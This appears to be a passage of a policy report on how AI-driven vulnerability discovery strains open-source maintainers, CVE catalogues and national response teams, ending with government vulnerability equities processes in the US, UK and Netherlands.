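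The backlog grows without limit only if reports keep arriving at a high rate, and they may not, because each discovery leaves one flaw fewer to find. If programmers add two new flaws a month to this program, the backlog peaks at about 80 after 15 months and clears in a little under four years. Faghani's long-run condition is therefore that average arrivals stay below average repair capacity. Over the long run, arrivals depend on how many new flaws programmers write.

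Overload also makes triage worse. In the model, triage quality stays at 1 as long as the team can sort every report that arrives, then falls to 1 / (1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)). Here *L* is the number of reports arriving divided by the number the team can sort, and *γ* measures how strongly overload reduces quality. If *γ* is 1 and twice as many reports arrive as the team can sort, quality halves and serious flaws wait behind minor ones.

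Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with flaws discovered at one to ten times the normal pace. As the pace rose, backlogs grew and attackers took over important systems sooner. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs and discovery at eight times the normal pace, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. In the summary, Faghani recommends weakening connections over faster repair for networks of this kind, but faster repair gave the lower risk score in this comparison.

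All the inputs are invented, and Faghani offers the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement. The results depend heavily on the assumption that a flaw endangers a system only after someone has found it and put it in the queue, so more discovery can only raise the risk until repairs catch up. This is reasonable if attackers wait for leaks and published reports, but wrong if they can search the same code, as the repeated discoveries of the PHP flaw suggest they can. The condition on arrivals and capacity holds either way, and it can be applied to real maintainers.

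### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws is the best public record of such a queue. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 22 May 2026 with those for 2 November, 164 days later.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
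| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched reports tripled. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

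Fixing did not speed up either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, recorded 421 patches around the end of August. That works out at a little over three a day both before and after.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within their 90 days, some fixes had gone unnoticed, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down. The November figures show that the first reason is not enough to explain the lack of fixes. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 reports that maintainers had received by May, 61% of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

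The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November, and the number of unanswered reports rose from 145 to 1,452. Anthropic's policy, stated in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, is to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". Either the pacing isn't working or many reports are going to projects where nobody reads them.

Findings are also waiting to be reported. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of them. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so duplicate known problems and need no report, but Anthropic says a lack of capacity is delaying reports of many real flaws. Anthropic's other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

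In the May figures, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%) but only about 2% of the rest, an encouraging sign that they were prioritising the most severe ones. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but the programme was only a few weeks old and the average excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

### How far to trust the count

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Garrity later compared the dashboard with the public ledger of individual findings and could match only 202 of the 421 claimed patches, spread over 113 projects, so outsiders could confirm about half of the repairs.

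Some distortions in the count make the backlog look larger than it is. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer has decided to leave alone, perhaps because no attacker could reach it. Anthropic counts it as valid, and once reported it stays in the unpatched total permanently. Reports sent unchecked may be false or describe ordinary bugs, as most of curl's 45 did. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures also cover other Claude models, so part of the increase may come from counting more models' findings.

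Fixes that maintainers don't announce also make the backlog look larger than it is, because Anthropic has to search for them itself. Coopersmith recorded that 88 of the 97 patches known in May had a public identifier, so at least nine had none. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found that many of its reports duplicated others it had made and stopped counting the duplicates, which made November's total lower than October's. The change makes the count of distinct flaws more accurate, but maintainers had still received the duplicates, so the figure of 21 a day understates how many reports they had to read.

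None of this seems large enough to have stopped the backlog from growing. Suppose that half of the new reports needed no repair and that Anthropic missed half of the fixes. About 11 flaws a day would have needed repair, and maintainers would have fixed between six and seven. The backlog would still have grown by about four a day.

### Mosk's study of the Glasswing firms

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reaches a more optimistic result by starting with flaws that are already public. The data are 176,384 CVE records from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database.

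Mosk follows IBM and the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, all of which had early access to Mythos Preview. Most of the analysis compares these 13 organisations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk subtracts the change at firms without the model from the change at firms with it, which cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. Mosk also included nine Russian firms, but they published only ten flaws in the period, so the comparison is in practice with China.

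Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. The disclosed flaws were mostly new discoveries, not old ones released in bulk, since the typical time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The rise was smaller, about 40%, relative to 26 large firms outside China, but that comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

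To see whether repairs slowed, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors. The Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix the reported flaws, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The estimate for the share fixed within 90 days is too imprecise to help, because it is compatible with a fall of 28 percentage points. Linux distributors shipped fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software as quickly as before, typically within a day of publication.

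Attackers did not obviously benefit from the extra disclosures. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds from a baseline of 1.4%. Mosk calls this result suggestive, not established. The number of exploited flaws did not change.

The percentage could fall even if no attacks were prevented. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If each firm publishes 36 more flaws a month, the total rises to about 850, and the same 6.5 exploited flaws make up only 0.8% of it. The result does show that attackers were not using most of the newly published flaws. It will take longer to learn whether attackers would have found them later, because before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already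 developed most of the zero-days they used in the summer.

The comparison has other weak points. Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, which are much larger than the Chinese ones. The Chinese firms mostly make routers and similar equipment, and evidence of attacks on their products tends to emerge months late. In the main comparison window, only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products counted as exploited within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms.

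### Large vendors and small projects

Mosk found no slowdown in repair, but Anthropic's figures show a growing number of unrepaired flaws. The obvious explanation is that Microsoft and Cisco pay staff to fix their code, while many of the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard depend on volunteers.

Some evidence supports this. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day on the dashboard. Anthropic says this is because companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated process.

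Open-source projects also differ from one another. The remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the office suite LibreOffice and wolfSSL accounted for 37 of the 95 CVE records listed on the dashboard in November. curl, which has a practised security team, dealt with most of its 45 reports within weeks. How well repairs keep up with reports probably depends more on whether a project has people available for security work than on whether it is commercial or open-source. This is an inference, because neither Mosk nor Anthropic sorts projects by staff.

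Staffing is also only part of the explanation, because the two sources count different things. Anthropic counts every report from the day it sends it. Mosk can count only flaws that a vendor has fixed and published, so a flaw still waiting in Microsoft's internal queue is not counted. Mosk measured an increase of roughly 470 disclosures a month, or fewer than 3,000 over half a year, while Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Some of the difference may well be backlog, but not all of it, because vendors repair many flaws without a separate CVE record. Mosk accepts that repair capacity may be a constraint for flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

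The large firms' success may add to the load on other vendors. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. The numbers per researcher are small, and part of the change may continue an earlier trend. But if the shift is real, more reports are going to vendors outside the group, some of which can't pay for repairs as the large firms can.

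Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in November that the rush of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a report cited in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). That would fit the queue model, in which fewer reports arrive as the old flaws run out. The same may not happen in every project, since Linux has far more developers than most, and a stronger model can find more flaws after they seemed to have run out.

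### From a finished patch to a repaired machine

The people who install patches also have a queue to work through. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July 2026, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In May, Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

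Larger batches of patches carry more risk even if each patch is as good as before. If one fix in a thousand broke something important, an organisation that installed 100 of them would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. With 622, the chance would be about 46%.

Many people thought they saw this happening in mid-November, when nine well-known services failed within six days. Hochstein (2026) collected the stated causes in *Incidents in the news*.

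| Service | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | In part, a failed server upgrade |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | New equipment overloaded an old network |
| Workday (payroll software) | 13 November | A backup site wrote to live databases |
| Anthropic | 13 November | None given |
| United Airlines | 16 November | None given |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
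| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A patch for the PHP flaws |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | None given |

The cause given for Microsoft comes from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the FAA's trouble began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which is unrelated to AI.

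Of the nine outages, only the NSA's has been explicitly linked to a vulnerability patch. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress that the rush to fix vulnerabilities caused the outages, and Senator Mark Warner also blamed it. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke more broadly of "maintenance and technical changes". In *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Gioino (2026) reports that the research chief of Downdetector, a website where people report failures, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend in outages. Apple's update or Microsoft's upgrade may have included urgent security fixes, but neither company's explanation establishes that. Hurried patching is a plausible cause of some of the other eight outages, but it is unproven for all of them.

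The NSA has unusual expertise and strong reasons to hurry, but it was still dealing with PHP's October fixes nearly four weeks after their release, when the repair went wrong and slowed down its internal network. Anthropic advises operators to shorten their testing, which gives attackers less time but also makes such accidents more likely. For most organisations, installing a patch on a few machines first and watching them for a day seems better than choosing between speed and caution.

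Some users can't install a fix because it never reached the version they run. Developers usually fix the main branch, the copy of the code they are working on, and then backport the fix, which means copying it into released versions. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for projects that had skipped backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he put the results "in the thousands". Maintainers generally knew that the change fixed a vulnerability, but they forgot to backport it, or had set up automation that nobody used or that didn't work. Many of the changes mention a security advisory number, so an attacker can search for them.

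The same has happened to flaws found by AI. In February 2026 Anthropic publicised three of the flaws Claude had found. *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026) reports that two of the fixes did not appear in any release and that none of the three flaws seemed to have a CVE record. The dashboard is ambiguous about whether the fixes it counts have been released. Its main page defines a patched flaw as one with a released fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed", which could mean in the main branch. Some of the 629 repairs may therefore not have been available to ordinary users.

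Old devices are the hardest case. A manufacturer that has stopped supporting a router has zero repair capacity in the queue model, so every newly discovered flaw stays open as long as anyone uses the device. In Mosk's data, the first evidence of an attack typically came 175 days after publication for exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products, mostly routers and cameras, and on the day of publication for those in the Glasswing firms' products. Slow detection accounts for some of that difference, but attackers can evidently still use flaws in such devices long after publication. Once support has ended, the only remedy is to advise owners to disconnect or replace the device, and many will never hear that advice.

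### What AI-written patches and money have achieved

If AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, the natural response is to have AI write the repairs too. Companies applied 2,100 patches from Claude Security in three weeks, so they are willing to use such repairs on a large scale. Anthropic has not said how many of these patches later proved wrong or incomplete, as some in the AI Cyber Challenge did. Anthropic also suggests fixes to open-source projects where it can, but repairs there have held steady at three a day, so this doesn't seem to have made much difference yet.

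This is probably because writing the patch is a small part of the work. Suppose a report takes a maintainer ten hours, including three to write the fix. A perfect ready-made patch cuts the total to seven hours, so the maintainer can handle about 43% more reports. To keep the number of unpatched reports on the dashboard from rising, maintainers would have had to make more than six times as many repairs. AI would also need to take over most of the assessment, testing and release, and maintainers would have to trust it to do so.

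Money could pay for some of those hours. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Spread over 680 projects, the donations would come to less than $6,000 each. Anthropic later formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers process reports. Neither Anthropic's May update nor its dashboard gives the number of repairs resulting from this support. The PHP Foundation's extra hire is a clearer result, though a small one.

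The sums needed are not enormous, though. If an average report takes one working day to handle, 21 reports a day would require about 35 full-time jobs. At $200,000 per job, including overheads, they would cost around $7 million a year, and clearing the existing backlog would cost about $4 million more. Even at five days per report, the annual cost would be about $35 million, a third of what Anthropic set aside in credits.

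Turning the money into the right people's time is harder. Those 35 jobs, divided among 680 projects, come to about eleven working days a year for each project, and the only person who knows the code may already have a full-time job and not want to leave it. Small yearly contracts with existing maintainers would suit some projects. Others would do better with a shared team of engineers who learn several related programs and stay with them, handling reports from triage to release. OpenAI's Patch the Planet already lends engineers in roughly this way, but maintainers need to know that those engineers will still be there when the next batch of reports arrives.

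## Sharing remedies with everyone who needs them

Once a maintainer releases a fix, everyone who runs the software needs to hear about it. The second half of norm 13(j) asks states to share information on available remedies. Most of that information reaches the public through a few public catalogues, the largest of which received more than twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025.

### From an advisory to a national alert

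News of a flaw starts with the maintainer's advisory and the flaw's CVE record. A bare record may contain little more than an identifier, a short description and a link. Enrichment adds a severity score, the type of mistake, and an exact list of affected products and versions, all in a form that software can read. A hospital's scanning tool, for example, compares that list with the programs on its machines. If the versions are missing, the tool finds no match and doesn't warn the hospital.

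National response teams pick out the records that matter in their country, add advice and contact the organisations at risk. They also issue general warnings. Hendrix and Faler record that in May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Some agencies also list the flaws that attackers have already used, most famously in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

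For years, NIST, the US standards institute, did much of the world's enrichment for free in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026 it decided to enrich only some records, leaving the others with whatever details their issuer supplied. This does little harm to curl's users, because curl's team lists affected versions carefully, but it matters a good deal when a vendor writes only one vague sentence. Because NIST is an American agency, its choices will presumably suit American users better than people who rely on software that is common only in other countries.

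The CVE programme has long depended on the US government, which pays for it through CISA and contracts MITRE, an American non-profit, to run it. In April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. The programme has continued since, but a US budget decision could still interrupt a service used worldwide.

Europe and China have their own databases. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened one in May 2025 that gives flaws European identifiers and combines CVE records with information from vendors and national response teams. It would be useful if the American service failed, but it draws heavily on the same records. China's national database includes some flaws that have no CVE record. In Mosk's data these added only about 0.4% to the total, but they may matter a lot to anyone who runs the affected products.

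### A catalogue that doubled in a year

The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 on the afternoon of 13 November. The next morning, CVE.ICU, a website that tracks CVE records, listed 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The lower count works out to about 308 records a day in 2026, up from 132 a day in 2025.

Hardly anyone had planned for this. The usual forecasts come from FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of people who respond to attacks. Its forecast for 2025 had an average error of only 7.48%, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026) reported that FIRST's initial central estimate for 2026 was 59,427 CVEs. FIRST later raised it to about 66,000.

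| Count or forecast | CVE records |
|---|---|
| Published in 2025 (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 |
| FIRST's first central forecast for 2026 | 59,427 |
| FIRST's revised forecast, June 2026 | about 66,000 |
| Published in 2026 by the morning of 14 November (CVE.ICU) | 97,664 |
| Level that FIRST gave a 10% chance of being exceeded | 118,000 |

DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) notes that the catalogue passed the revised forecast in September. It then grew by almost 32,000 records in at most 74 days, or at least 428 a day, a rate that would bring the year's total to about 118,000. FIRST's Éireann Leverett had told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of an even higher total. The central estimates were therefore much too low, but the warning about an extreme year was sound, and an agency that had staffed for the upper end of the range would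 have been far better prepared.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to searches with AI. Anthropic runs the best-known programme, but VulnCheck directly credits it with only 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of the AI-driven increase comes from the many other researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools.

Some of the increase in CVE records comes from changes in record-keeping. GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws that had never had a record (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The Linux kernel team assigns identifiers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". That policy made it the third-largest publisher of records in 2025 (jericho, *what do 2025 cve numbers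 mean*, 2026). But the catalogue leaves out flaws in the small, short-lived applications that people have AI assistants write for them, because nobody requests a record for a program with one user.

### How many flaws need fast action

FIRST argues that the growing number of published flaws matters less than it seems to, because only a small, steady share needs a fast response. It expects teams that patch live systems to have about the same workload as before, and teams that maintain code to have roughly twice as much work. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, agrees in its summary of the argument, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), that more vulnerabilities "do not necessarily mean more risk".

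Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones, according to figures from Cisco's research unit Talos in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. An organisation can install hundreds of these fixes in one update, so its work depends more on how many products it runs than on how many flaws each one has.

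So far, attackers have exploited AI-found flaws at about the same low rate as flaws in general. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-found flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). CyberScoop reported that they had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, which is also about 1%.

The word "steady" is harder to defend. VulnCheck puts the exploited share in 2026 at a stable 1.4% or so. At that share, an increase in total flaws from 48,150 to 100,222 would raise the number exploited from about 670 to about 1,400, giving defenders twice as many urgent flaws to deal with. Direct counts of exploited flaws have all grown, though more slowly than that.

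| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVE records per day | 132 | 308 (to mid-November) | +133% |
| Flaws added to CISA's exploited list | 224 (to late November) | 324 (to 27 November) | +45% |
| Exploited flaws per month, by Google's count | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) | +71% |
| Exploited zero-days per month, by Google's count | 8 | 11 (January to August) | +38% |

The CISA figures come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and the Google figures come from Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Talos looked at an earlier period and found that additions to CISA's list rose by 37%.

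If Google's monthly total includes zero-days, the number of other exploited flaws rose from 2.5 a month to 7. Attackers began using these other flaws when a remedy, or at least a public warning, already existed. These flaws account for more than half of the increase, and they matter most for norm 13(j) because they are the ones that better sharing of remedies could help with.

Google rated 131 of January's new flaws as high-risk and 350 of August's, an increase of 167%, while total disclosures rose by 113%. Few of these flaws will be used in an attack, but defenders don't know in advance which ones.

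Lists of exploited flaws help with that choice, but they are incomplete and come late. VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws that were published in 2025. CISA added only 245 flaws, of any age, to its list that year, so a team that relied on CISA's list alone would have heard of fewer than 60% of VulnCheck's total. A flaw gets onto such a list only after somebody notices an attack, which is less likely in countries with few investigators.

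### Who could search first

Nearly all the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were American, and companies in China and Russia could not use it. Mosk's comparison suggests that early access considerably affected how many flaws a firm disclosed.

None of this breaches norm 13(j), because the norm is addressed to states and a model that finds flaws is not a remedy. It is harder to say whether such private access serves the norm's aim of limiting threats.

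The argument for restricting access is that a general release would also have helped attackers. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* repeats a report that Anthropic delayed the model's rollout because of this worry. One criminal group's planned mass attack showed that the danger was real. The group's zero-day exploit was the first that Google Threat Intelligence Group believed someone had developed with AI. The selected firms also make software that people use worldwide, so a repair to Windows or the Linux kernel protects a ministry in Beijing or Moscow as well as one in Washington, provided the ministry can get the update and installs it.

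However, many countries depend partly on software that none of the selected firms makes, such as locally written tax systems or cheap routers from vendors outside the programme. That software was not searched in the same way, while attackers used whatever models they could get. As far as anyone knows, the criminals in Google's report did not use Mythos Preview, so withholding it did not stop them, and it left the excluded vendors without a comparable tool to defend their products.

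Governments took up the issue at the Global Mechanism in July. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), France warned of "a new digital divide" between those with access to frontier models and those without, and between those who can and can't assess the models' risks independently. China objected to "small circle governance" by one country and its companies and proposed global standards for testing large models, though these would not give any vendor a model to search its code with. Canada, citing a joint statement by five allied cybersecurity agencies, gave governments and companies the good advice to build frontier-capable models into their defences, though many of the states present had no way to do so in July.

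A head start of a few months for the makers of very widely used software seems compatible with the norm's aim, because the fixes go to all their users, who are everywhere. This case weakens over time. By August, downloadable models had nearly caught up with restricted ones at building browser exploits, though the restricted models kept an advantage on well-examined code. Once attackers have a nearly equal model, keeping the best one from honest vendors does more harm and prevents less. A developer that can't share its model could at least search important products made by vendors outside the group and report the flaws in the ordinary way, if those vendors would let it see their code.

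A downloadable model would not solve the problem for most countries. Someone has to run it, check what it finds and repair the code, and even a country that writes little software needs people to install other countries' fixes.

### A small response team at the end of the chain

Suppose a small island state has a national response team of four. If one of them spends a minute checking whether each new CVE record affects anything in the country, 308 records a day take just over five hours. If each record takes five minutes because enrichment is missing, the job takes almost 26 hours a day, weekends included. That would fill the working day of more than three people and leave less than one person's time for everything else.

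CISA's list of exploited flaws is much more manageable, since it has grown by about one a day in 2026. A team of four can read the new entry each morning, check whether the government, the hospitals or the telephone company use the product, and call any that do. The team needs an up-to-date inventory of these organizations' software, and it will miss exploited flaws that CISA hasn't listed.

Developing and small island states gave similar accounts in July. Kiribati told the meeting that attacks fall hardest on states with "the thinnest technical workforce". Malawi said it lacked skilled staff, forensic tools and steady funding, and already found it difficult to respond to a single incident. The Bahamas, which launched its national response team only in December 2023, asked for threat information to be "genuinely accessible to small island states". According to the United Nations transcript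 of the meeting on capacity building, Malawi and Rwanda both said that many developing countries lack resources and expertise, not commitment. Germany, which has far more resources and expertise, acknowledged that having to reprioritise patching particularly strains small countries.

In June 2025, a ransomware attack encrypted Tonga's national health information system, which held the medical records of the entire population, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Partners helped restore the system, which shows how much a small state depends on outside help after an attack. Tonga did not say whether the attackers had used a software flaw, so it is unclear whether a patch would have prevented the attack.

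Users who have been warned about a flaw may still struggle to get the remedy. The first submarine cable to reach Kiribati's capital arrived only in 2025, and the country still depends on a few cables, landing stations and satellite links. Large monthly updates are presumably slow and expensive to download on its more remote islands. In the transcript of the United Nations meeting on norms, Nicaragua complained that sanctions restrict access to software and digital services. Where a vendor is not allowed to sell a support contract, users may learn from a public advisory about a remedy they cannot lawfully obtain.

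A regional desk could do much of the sorting once for all the countries it serves. Tonga spoke on behalf of fifteen members of the Pacific Islands Forum, including Australia and New Zealand. If each of the other thirteen needed three people to read every unenriched record, they would need 39 in total, while a single desk could do the reading with three. Its staff could then send each country a short, plain-language list based on that country's inventory. The desk could build on existing cooperation. Tuvalu already works with the Pacific Security Operations Network and with Australia's cybersecurity centre, and Brazil credits CSIRT Americas, a regional network of response teams, with helping countries to share information on threats and vulnerabilities.

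Richer states have a selfish reason to pay for such a desk. Brazil argued that a vulnerability left open in one state can be exploited "against all". Canada described a recent joint advisory about large covert networks of internet-connected devices that attackers use to hide where their operations come from. An unpatched router in a country with four responders can become part of such a network and be used to attack a richer one.

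The money would also have to cover people who visit the hospital and install the update. Norm 13(j) mentions only information, and a state can reasonably claim to have shared that by publishing a list online, such as CISA's, which Kiribati and Malawi can already read for free.

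## When a state finds a flaw itself, and must report it or keep it

A state cannot share information on a remedy until one exists, and that requires somebody to tell the maintainer about the flaw. Sometimes the only people who know of the flaw work for one of the state's own agencies and would rather use it than report it. Retention is a state's decision to keep a vulnerability secret, and a stockpile is the set of vulnerabilities it has retained. A few governments have an equities process, which is a procedure for deciding whether to report a vulnerability or keep it for their own use.

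### Why states keep flaws, and how EternalBlue escaped

Intelligence agencies use secret flaws to read the files and messages of people who protect them carefully. Armed forces want to be able to disable an opponent's computers when an operation begins. Police forces mostly want to open phones. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how governments turned to hacking tools when encryption kept them out of suspects' devices, and how this created a market for flaws. When GCHQ (2018), the British signals intelligence agency, first published its equities process, it acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds.

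Others may start using a flaw that an agency keeps secret. The NSA built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing and reportedly used it for more than five years. After learning that someone had taken its tools, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used it to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya, which was more destructive, followed in June. Flashpoint (2017), a security firm, attributed the "rampant propagation" of both to a Windows vulnerability.

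The tools got out without anyone having to rediscover the flaw. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that an outsider would find and publish it within five years was about 25%, which a careful committee might have accepted. Using a flaw can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools, possibly captured during an NSA attack, since March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

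The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so slow installation was also to blame. Earlier disclosure would have given hospitals years to install it, though some would probably still not have done so.

### The American process, step by step

The Shadow Brokers' leaks led to demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). That November the White House published the U.S. government's rules in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new vulnerability that is not public, so an agency can't avoid review just because someone else found the flaw.

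The Equities Review Board makes the decisions and normally meets monthly. Its ten members represent the budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, and none represents software companies. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, also runs the secretariat.

1. An agency that learns of a flaw notifies the secretariat as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
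2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. An agency with an interest at stake has five business days to agree or object. If it objects, the agencies' experts discuss the case within seven business days.
4. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until it becomes public or stops being dangerous.

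The board's questions about defense include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether the vendor would issue a patch that users would install. The board also asks what the government could achieve by exploiting the flaw and whether another method would work as well. Finally, it considers how relations with industry and foreign partners would change if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

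The charter's exceptions are wide. Agreements with foreign partners or private companies can limit what the government may disclose. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid outsiders to open a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter still allows agencies to avoid review this way. It also excludes poorly configured devices and products designed without any security, which it does not count as vulnerabilities.

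The secretariat reports annually, including at least an unclassified summary. A December 2019 statute (available on GovInfo) requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process to the congressional intelligence committees. The first public figures, released in early 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. It had first reviewed ten of them in earlier years and had presumably kept them until then. The government did not publish how many flaws it was still keeping, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were most of the flaws it knew about or a small part.

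### Who decides in Britain and the Netherlands

Only a few countries had acknowledged having an equities process before Britain published its own in 2018, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. Britain keeps the decision closer to its intelligence agencies. IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes a technical panel, a GCHQ board and an oversight committee, with every decision reviewed within twelve months. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, also takes part.

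*The Equities Process*, published by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), gives Britain's test for keeping a flaw as a "clear and overriding national security benefit". The commissioner is a senior judge who oversees surveillance independently of the agencies. He or she first reviewed the process at GCHQ's request, and has had a legal mandate to do so since December 2022. The American test is worded similarly, but the safeguards differ. Departments responsible for trade, energy and diplomacy vote on the American board, while Britain has an overseer with no stake in the outcome.

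Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the arrangement and called the view that every flaw should be disclosed "naïve". In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argues that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say. This is a good reason to include defenders in the decision, though it doesn't show that any particular flaw is worth keeping secret.

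Under the Dutch Computer Crime Act III, in force since 2019, police who learn of an unknown flaw while hacking a suspect's device must report it to the manufacturer. A prosecutor can delay the report only for a weighty investigative reason and with the authorisation of an investigating judge, who gains nothing from the delay. But police who buy a finished hacking tool may never learn which flaw it uses, and then they have nothing to report.

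### Proposals to change the American process

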